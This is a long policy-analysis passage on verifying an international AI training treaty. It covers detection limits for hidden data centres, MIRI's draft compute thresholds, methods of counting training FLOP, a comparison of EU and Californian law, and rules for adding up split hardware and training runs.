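Koopmanschap and Barten tried to establish the size at which each detection method stops working. They compared sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, first assuming that nobody was trying to hide them. They concluded that outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, and that detection gets much harder below that.

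Their main evidence concerns cooling. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. According to manufacturers' designs and engineering guides, a 10-megawatt site needs large water-cooling equipment, although its computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that small is unusual, since a US government survey found them on only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

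They also used results from a data-centre classifier by Joshua Clymer. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be well below 10.

Electricity records are less specific. A utility's accounts show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a large hospital. It could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 of those with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A foreign verifier would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, whereas it can buy or take satellite images without asking anyone.

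Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be missing. Of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay untraced, and they treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is weak, because a million H100s would be about ten times the American reporting threshold.

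The two researchers acknowledge other limits to the 10,000 figure. It rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The researchers left out legal and commercial obstacles and did not study how rival states would check each other's enforcement. They also cannot rule out that a state actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Scher and colleagues also give about 10,000 as the size that intelligence services can probably locate, but they show no calculation.

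The physical signs depend on megawatts rather than on operations. As chips become more efficient, a 10-megawatt site will hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Requiring more than outsiders can find

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that outsiders can expect to find on their own, which has about 10,000. Scher and colleagues chose the limit so that a banned run would take two years on undeclared chips. In two years, an undeclared site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the largest run the online critic mentioned. Satellites alone could therefore support a ban on runs above about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

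For smaller clusters, the verifier depends mainly on the state where the chips are. A government can order owners to report, demand sales records from distributors, interview the technicians who build data centres and send the police to search a building. Scher and colleagues rated how useful such methods would be to foreign verifiers for clusters of different sizes. For clusters of 16, they gave the highest rating to compulsory reporting, sales records, black-market intelligence and whistleblowers. They rated inspections as only somewhat useful, presumably because inspectors must first know where to look. These ratings are their own judgement, and nobody has tested them. Sales records will also miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

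The draft is also meant to reduce the number of small sites. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. A verifier that found 200 chips in an office basement would then not have to tell that site apart from hundreds of similar lawful ones.

There is a reasonable argument for a reporting duty that outsiders can't fully check. Most companies obey reporting laws, and an employee who sees an unreported cluster knows that it is illegal. If the verifier finds one, it can establish a breach by counting chips, without proving what they were computing. But honest governments will make mistakes. A state that overlooks a university laboratory with 20 H100s has filed a false register, and its rivals may not be able to tell this from deliberate concealment. A low limit makes most sense if the parties treat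 a register as well supported for large sites and as largely the state's word for small ones.

### Starting with the largest sites

States could also declare their largest clusters first. Scher and colleagues include a schedule for this in an appendix. The times in the table use the same assumptions as the calculation for 16 chips.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration deadline |
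|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The search would start with the largest clusters because they are the easiest to find and could be used to break the training limits fastest. On the first day, officials and international staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips. By day 10, they would be using sales records and interviews to find clusters of more than 1,000 chips. Between day 100 and the end of the second year, governments would look for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

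The drafters expect this to bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because they think a few facilities hold the vast majority. They base this projection on a curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips in its search for large data centres, so monitoring on the first day would depend heavily on owners and governments naming sites missing from the public record.

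The schedule also conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives states 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16. The appendix partly explains the difference. Owners of all such clusters would have to report them to their own governments from day 1, and the two years are for finding any that go unreported. But a government still searching on day 120 would have to submit a register it knew might be incomplete. The treaty could avoid this by setting one deadline for declaring known clusters and a later one for completing the search.

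Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting small clusters report later would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Their appendix limits this risk by requiring every owner to report at the start. Their notes on the main text describe a looser version, in which the reporting duty itself would apply to sites above 100,000 in the first 10 days and to those above 10,000 in the next 30.

A treaty could also cover only clusters large enough for outsiders to check. The drafters point to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement on that model might require declarations only above 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would be much easier to verify, but an undeclared cluster of 9,000 would be legal and could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 31 hours.

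## Deciding which training runs count

A verifier can tell from a declared cluster how much a state could train, but not what it has trained or is about to train. Several draft treaties therefore also limit individual training runs. These limits work only if a developer, its government and a foreign inspector calculate roughly the same number of operations for the same run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that no standard method exists for counting operations.

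### Two ways to count the same run

One method starts from the model. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it multiplies roughly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, which makes about two operations per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives:

**total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

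The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 H100s.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison because Meta published unusually full details. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens with 16,384 H100s. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days for the whole cluster, at a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent:

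- From the model: 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- From the hardware: 16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 6.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16 percent higher, partly because the short formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention takes more computation as passages get longer, and about 5 percent of the training used passages of 131,000 tokens. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues came to 4.06 × 10²⁵. The utilisation figure could explain much of the remaining gap, since a utilisation of 38 percent would lower the hardware figure to 4.2 × 10²⁵. Chip-hours may also include time machines spent restarting after faults.

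The gap can be much wider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example for an unnamed language model with one billion parameters. The Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by an assumed utilisation of 50 percent and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The other formula would give that total only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the examples. Either utilisation was much lower than the Commission assumed, or many of the chip-hours were used for work the formula doesn't count, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

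Using the wrong number of parameters causes errors too. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but, as a "mixture-of-experts" model, uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only the parameters in use are counted and 6.0 × 10²⁵ if all of them are. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only those in use. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some measuring software also halves the total by counting a multiplication and an addition done together as one operation.

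The Commission lets developers estimate compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is tolerable when exceeding a threshold only leads to paperwork. It matters more when exceeding the threshold is illegal, because a developer that honestly declared 8 × 10²³ FLOP could have performed 1.04 × 10²⁴ and broken MIRI's ban.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can investigate if they diverge. A treaty would need this check more than the EU does, because rival states could not assume that developers' reports were honest. *FLOP around and find out* points out that existing thresholds rely entirely on such reports.

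### What to include in the total

An agreement must also specify which operations belong to a run. The main choices are how to treat number formats, failed and experimental runs, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, and the computation needed when people use the finished model.

Chips perform more operations per second with shorter number formats, so the same chip time can produce different operation totals. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, does the same, on the grounds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations.

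Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher. Their definition doesn't include a conversion method. If equivalence follows bit length, as it does in TPP, 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits are equivalent to 5 × 10²³ at 16 bits, and the run counts as 10²⁴. A run of 6 × 10²³ operations at 32 bits counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and would be illegal. Developers therefore can't lower their count by using shorter numbers, which could otherwise reduce it greatly. Erben and colleagues calculate that one type of 1-bit model uses about 38 times less energy for its arithmetic than a 16-bit model, so weighting operations by energy would reduce its count by the same factor.

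Developers run many experiments before a large training run, and they abandon some large runs. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include anything from them. The Commission leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what the staff learn from them. By contrast, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a project spends.

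The exclusions make sense for estimating what one model can do, but less so for a treaty, because a verifier comparing declared runs with a declared cluster's capacity needs to know how the rest of the chip time was used. Under MIRI's draft, a state must report a run above the lowest threshold before it starts, so a run that later failed would already be on record.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is public. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing the data. Erben and colleagues would prefer not to count this computation, since developers can reuse the data for other models and auditors struggle to tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things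 to count.

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, creates a similar gap. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the teacher toward the student's total. A student trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even if its teacher took 10²⁶.

The six-operation formula also undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If a model makes ten equally long attempts at a task and is trained on only one, it uses 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter for each token it is trained on, more than four times the formula's six. A hardware count automatically includes the discarded attempts. MIRI's draft leaves open whether they belong in the total.

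Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The AI Act adds the computation used for fine-tuning to the computation already used to train that model. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate, lower limit for post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial run. They count 50 to 100 existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could forbid large modifications. Someone could still split a large modification into several small ones, so the treaty would need a rule for adding them up.

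The EU AI Act counts computation used in activities before deployment, and MIRI's thresholds apply to processes that change a model's parameters, so neither includes the computation spent answering users' questions.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals and laws

MIRI's draft has three thresholds for training. A state must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and give international staff supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

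Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless and a hobbyist would not exceed it by accident. They put the ban slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, which they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. They set the limit low because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Their precedent is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical cap avoids disputes over how to interpret a description.

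Other treaty proposals differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. A later proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would stop training above a fixed limit, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as 10²⁵ FLOP. The table lists these proposals alongside the laws.

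| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Draft |
| | 10²³ | Ban on post-training | |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation | Proposal |
| | 10²⁴ | Training only by an international consortium | |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Training only by a joint international laboratory | Proposal |
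| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Regulation | Proposal |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | Proposal |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | Licence | Proposals |
| | 10²⁷ | Ban | |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Non-binding reading of a law in force |
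| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety information, reports of critical safety incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The highest threshold is a million times the lowest. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the lowest in 42 minutes and the highest in about 80 years. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about four times as much computation as the EU's higher threshold and about 38 times as much as MIRI would allow, but well below California's threshold.

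California's law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the least like a compute declaration. It mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. They do not have to tell the state before starting a large training run.

The EU's rules come closer, requiring a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

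The EU has amended the Act since the thresholds were set, mainly to deal with implementation problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The 10²⁵ threshold still appears to be in force.

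The consultation draft set the lower EU threshold at 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft with the later text. The Commission had based that figure partly on small models by universities and research nonprofits. It later decided that these were unrepresentative of the models it wanted to regulate, dropped them from its examples and raised the threshold to 10²³.

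### Is training compute a good guide to danger?

A FLOP threshold is based on the assumptions that more computation makes a model more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. Researchers have measured the relationship between computation and capability many times and call the results scaling laws. Scholefield and colleagues report that critics consider these to be patterns in past data rather than laws of nature. Developers can also make a model more capable with better data, distillation, post-training, or more computation each time somebody uses it.

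OpenAI's o1, a version of GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, is strong evidence for the critics. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training took little computation compared with the original run. Some of the improvement came from letting the model think for longer before answering, which a count of training operations would miss.

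Distillation can take even less compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek released models of up to 70 billion parameters that it had trained to imitate R1, using about 800,000 sample answers. If each answer was 10,000 tokens long, training the largest model on them once would take about 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about a third of the lowest reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. DeepSeek started from existing open models, so it did not have to repeat their much larger initial training.

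Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between initial training and capability has weakened, but they still consider training compute the best measure available before a model is in use. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capability and accepts compute as a substitute until better tests exist. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. They would use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time.

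Estimating compute in advance works well for a conventional large run, because the developer has to reserve chips and decide how much data to use before it starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main run that it will exceed a threshold. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to forecast if the developer keeps training for as long as scores improve. Developers also update some models so often that it is becoming unclear where one run ends and another begins.

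The other common defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to be an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. The EU uses its thresholds this way. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it exceeds the 10²³ threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk.

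The o1 case weakens this defence less than it first appears to. Reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, as Epoch AI notes, and a low enough threshold would cover the large run that produced the base model. DeepSeek's distilled models are a bigger problem. Their base models were already public, so a treaty signed today could not require advance notice of the runs that produced those base models.

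A filter can also select too many runs. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising it to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A treaty could accept many more declarations if each were a short form, but MIRI's draft requires inspectors from two governments to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in a week. Unnecessary declarations would therefore create a lot of work for inspectors.

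A ban depends more on how well compute predicts danger, since nobody examines the model before the rule applies. The Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include weather and chess models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, any model trained with slightly more compute would need an exemption. Yet a modification that used little compute but made a public model much more dangerous could be legal without a report.

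Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers report. This could expose a false declaration, but an honestly declared distilled model would also look suspicious. Developers would therefore need to name any teacher model in their declarations, even if the training total excluded the teacher's computation.

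## Adding up hardware and training that have been split

A developer that trains one model in three stages could declare one run or three, and a university with AI chips in three buildings could declare one cluster or three. The amount of computing is the same either way, but the choice can determine whether anything exceeds a threshold. An agreement therefore needs an aggregation rule that specifies which quantities states must add together before comparing the total with the threshold.

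Financial regulators dealt with this problem long ago. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that one person is behind several transactions on the same day, it must add them up. Federal law also makes it a crime to break a payment into smaller ones to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained. Lawyers call this structuring, and *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same word for the practice of AI developers splitting up their computing to stay under a regulatory limit.

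A bank clerk can add up a day's deposits without knowing the customers' motives, but a prosecutor has to prove intent. In 1994 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The prosecution had not shown that the gambler knew splitting the payment was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. A verifier would find a government's intentions even harder to prove, so a treaty has to rely mainly on adding up the hardware and training that have been split.

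MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, addresses split hardware in two ways. Its definition of a cluster adds up chips by site, connection and joint use. A later article forbids states from breaking up, hiding or reassigning chips so that a cluster no longer meets the definition, and from rotating small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The article on training has no matching rule. It sets limits for each run but leaves open whether several runs on one model count as one.

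Lowering the threshold until each part is large enough to report by itself would reduce the need to add parts up. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that this would also make tracking harder and more intrusive.

### Adding up by owner, site or connection

An ownership rule could count AI chips together if the same person owns, rents or controls them, directly or through other companies. Businesses already follow similar rules. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, California's SB 53 treats an AI developer as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

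An ownership rule would prevent a company from lowering its count by assigning chips to subsidiaries. But it would also add up unrelated chips. An investment fund with controlling stakes in four small companies, each with five H100s, would have to declare all 20. Cloud computing complicates the rule because one company owns the chips and another uses them. Both would have to declare them, and the verifier would count them twice unless the declarations listed owners and users separately.

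Some projects have no single owner to ask. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes efforts to train models on computers contributed by a community, and eventually to do so without a central coordinator. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers offer a partial answer. When a consortium has a model built and puts it on the market, the Commission usually holds the coordinator responsible, or else the consortium itself. A treaty could do the same while such projects still have a coordinator.

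A site rule could count AI chips together if they are in the same building or on the same enclosed property. Inspectors could check this with a map and a walk around the site, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses site totals for some ordinary chemicals. But the rule would also cover a commercial data centre where 20 unrelated tenants each keep one H100 to analyse medical images. The landlord would have to declare machines it has no right to open.

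A site rule can also be too narrow. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies now combine several data centres for one training run, and show a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 100 kilometres apart. Google may have good commercial reasons to spread out its hardware, such as limited power at any one site, but a site rule would still record several clusters where the developer has one.

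A connection rule could count AI chips together if data can pass between them at more than 25 gigabits per second, the speed in MIRI's draft. But many universities share national research networks with links of 100 gigabits per second or more, so on a literal reading, every AI chip in a country's universities would belong to one cluster. The revoked American order avoided this by counting only machines in a single data centre. A treaty could instead measure how much data the chips actually exchange, but the verifier would need the operators' traffic records as well as a plan of the cables.

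Newer training methods could let developers spread a very large run over scattered hardware. For this reason, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends limiting a cluster's memory as well as its computing power, and MIRI's draft also includes a memory limit.

Suppose a campus has 12 H100s in each of three buildings, connected only by an ordinary office network. Each building is below MIRI's limit of 16, but the campus has 36 chips in total. The table shows the largest cluster under each rule.

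| Rule | One university owns all three sets | Three companies own one set each |
|---|---|---|
| No adding up | 12 | 12 |
| Same owner | 36 | 12 |
| Same campus | 36 | 36 |
| Same building | 12 | 12 |
| Link above 25 Gbit/s | 12 | 12 |

The university exceeds the limit under both the owner rule and the campus rule. The three companies exceed it only under the campus rule, and none of them could know this without asking its neighbours how many chips they have. Under MIRI's draft, both results depend on whether a campus counts as one location.

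A treaty could require both a common owner and a common site, which would cover the university and exempt the companies. But it would miss one owner with 12 chips in each of three towns. Accepting either one would leave fewer gaps but cause more false alarms. If the duty is only to fill in a form, false alarms are probably the less harmful mistake.

### Adding up by time or by model

Chips and training need to be counted differently over time. A dealer who receives five H100s every Monday and sells them by Friday handles 260 in a year but never has more than five. Adding up the year's chips would make this small shop look like a large cluster. The sensible figure for hardware is the largest number of chips present on any one day.

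Training operations accumulate, so an agreement can reasonably add them up over a period. A time rule could read: *all training that a developer carries out within any 12 months counts together.* The word "any" matters because a calendar year would let the count restart every January. This rule would cover a university group that trains 120 unrelated small models in a year at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each. None of these runs would need a report under MIRI's draft, but their sum is about 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft allows for a single run.

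A descent rule adds up only the training that went into one model. It could be worded as "training runs count together if each starts from the parameters that an earlier one produced." This rule comes closest to what governments care about, because a model keeps most of what it learned in earlier stages.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2027, continues with 3 × 10²³ that September and adds 2 × 10²³ in June 2028:

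- Largest single run: 6 × 10²³ FLOP
- Largest total in any 12 months: 6 × 10²³ + 3 × 10²³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP
- Total by descent: 6 × 10²³ + 3 × 10²³ + 2 × 10²³ = 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Only the descent rule puts the model above 10²⁴. A time rule with an 18-month period would too, but it would count even more unrelated work.

If the September and June runs had each started from a copy of the January model, the developer would have two different models, with totals of 9 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and neither would exceed the limit. The rule therefore has to add up the compute used to train a model and the earlier models it was built from, but not other models built from the same starting point.

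Developers also make models by merging the parameters of existing ones, for example by averaging them. The European Commission counts the computing behind all the parameters that go into the merger. Because merged models often share a base model, a treaty would also need to say that the base is counted only once. If a base model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and two versions of it took another 1 × 10²³ each, adding the two versions' totals gives 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That counts the base twice, and the actual total is 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

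Descent rules cover a lot of harmless work on public models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If a hospital spent an afternoon adapting it to medical vocabulary, that total would count toward the hospital's run, and the hospital would break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes any training of models that existed before the agreement. Read literally, that limit would also stop the September and June runs in the example.

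But the post-training limit applies to one run at a time. A simple amendment would apply it to the total post-training that a developer and any companies under common control have done on a model since the agreement took effect or the model's initial training ended, whichever is later. The hospital's total would start at zero and grow with each later adjustment. Hospitals that adapted the same public model would each have their own total.

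MIRI's draft already adds up some split training through its definition of a training run. The definition includes large searches in which developers train many trial versions of a model to find good settings. It also includes self-play, in which a model improves over many rounds by competing against itself. An inspector could therefore treat a search or a series of rounds as one process, but the draft gives no test for when one process ends and the next begins. A descent rule would make that question less important for successive rounds, since it would add them together anyway.

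### How California and the EU add up training

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The law doesn't set a separate limit for later training.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, took the other approach before Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ through fine-tuning, SB 53 covers the result because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. SB 1047 would not have covered it, because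 the original model was below the threshold and so the fine-tuning did not start from a covered model.

Training compute is easy to add up when one company does all the training. SB 53 regulates developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If one company performs the first 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the model's total exceeds 10²⁶ although neither company's share does. A treaty should settle in advance which of them has to report. The second company is the better choice, since only it knows that the total has passed the limit, but it needs the first company's published figure to report accurately.

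The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the large initial training run. Any later work on the model that the provider does or pays for, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, so a new version number does not restart the compute count. The provider must estimate total compute before the initial run. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must keep tracking actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the total will pass that threshold.

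This running total is useful for a treaty because it gives an inspector a record to check. The Commission can already ask providers for information. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission has a different rule for a company that modifies somebody else's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that becomes a provider this way has to document only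 its own changes.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more computing on a larger model. With a fixed limit on operations, people who modify large models would reach the limit with less new data than people who modify small ones. A fraction is fair to developers, but it suits a safety treaty less well because it lets outsiders add more computing to more powerful models without taking on any duties. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training, for example, is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times the total that MIRI would allow for a new model.

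The one-third test also gives an odd result if three companies carry out the three runs in the earlier example. The first model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a company that modifies it becomes a provider if it uses more than 2 × 10²³. The second company uses 3 × 10²³ and becomes a provider. The third uses 2 × 10²³, which is exactly a third of the first model's training compute and 22 percent of the compute behind the version it started from. It stays outside the rule on either reading, even though its run takes the total past 10²⁴.

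The Commission expects few modifications to reach one third at present and may change its approach. That seems reasonable for a consumer market where the original provider already has duties. But if a treaty's ban applied to total training, each modifier would need to pass on a running total with the model.

### Letting cloud companies do the adding up

The Californian and European laws rely on developers to add up their own computing. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies should do it for their customers. They make five assumptions:

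- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- Cloud companies can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data. Most already collect these figures to bill customers and maintain the machines.
- They can identify their customers.
- They can share reports about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator, using codes instead of customers' names.
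- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. The proposal succeeds if it makes undetected training take three years or more, by which time other models will have moved ahead.

The cloud company first sorts each customer's jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the company accepts this. Otherwise it checks the job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines, each against a limit. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training.

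Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations at this stage if the law's threshold is 10²⁶. Jobs far below the legal threshold must be included in the calculation because they may be parts of a larger job.

The company then pools the customer's possible training jobs. It adds up jobs that follow one another, simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. If the pooled operations reach the legal threshold, or the pooled speed reaches a separate limit, the company flags the customer for inspection, without concluding that the customer has broken a rule.

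The speed limit follows from the assumption about time. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations per second:

- Three years: 3 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 9.46 × 10⁷ seconds
- Speed: 10²⁶ ÷ (9.46 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

That is the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. A company that rents 2,000 H100s to answer its users' questions would exceed it every day without training anything, and so would a weather service with a large enough contract. The total for successive jobs has a similar problem, because the cloud company adds up the jobs without knowing whether they are for the same model. A customer that trains ten unrelated models with 10²⁵ operations each would reach 10²⁶.

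Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer real cases. They consider this burden small because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That may be too optimistic, since many more companies can afford to run finished models. Inspectors would need a quick way to clear these companies, perhaps by checking whether the jobs built on one another's parameters. If they did not, the pooled total is not the training compute of any single model.

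The proposal is supported by reasoning and has not been tested in a trial. Seferis and Fist note that the public records of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training, so nobody has measured how many ordinary customers the rule would flag. The procedure takes running and already booked jobs as its input, so a legal version would have to state how long finished jobs remain in the total. Three years would fit the reasoning behind the speed limit.

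When a large developer owns its data centres, the cloud company and the customer are the same firm, which would be reporting on itself. A treaty could require such firms to send the same job records to an outside body, but it could not rely on a supplier with separate interests to confirm them.

### Who adds up when the parts lie in different states

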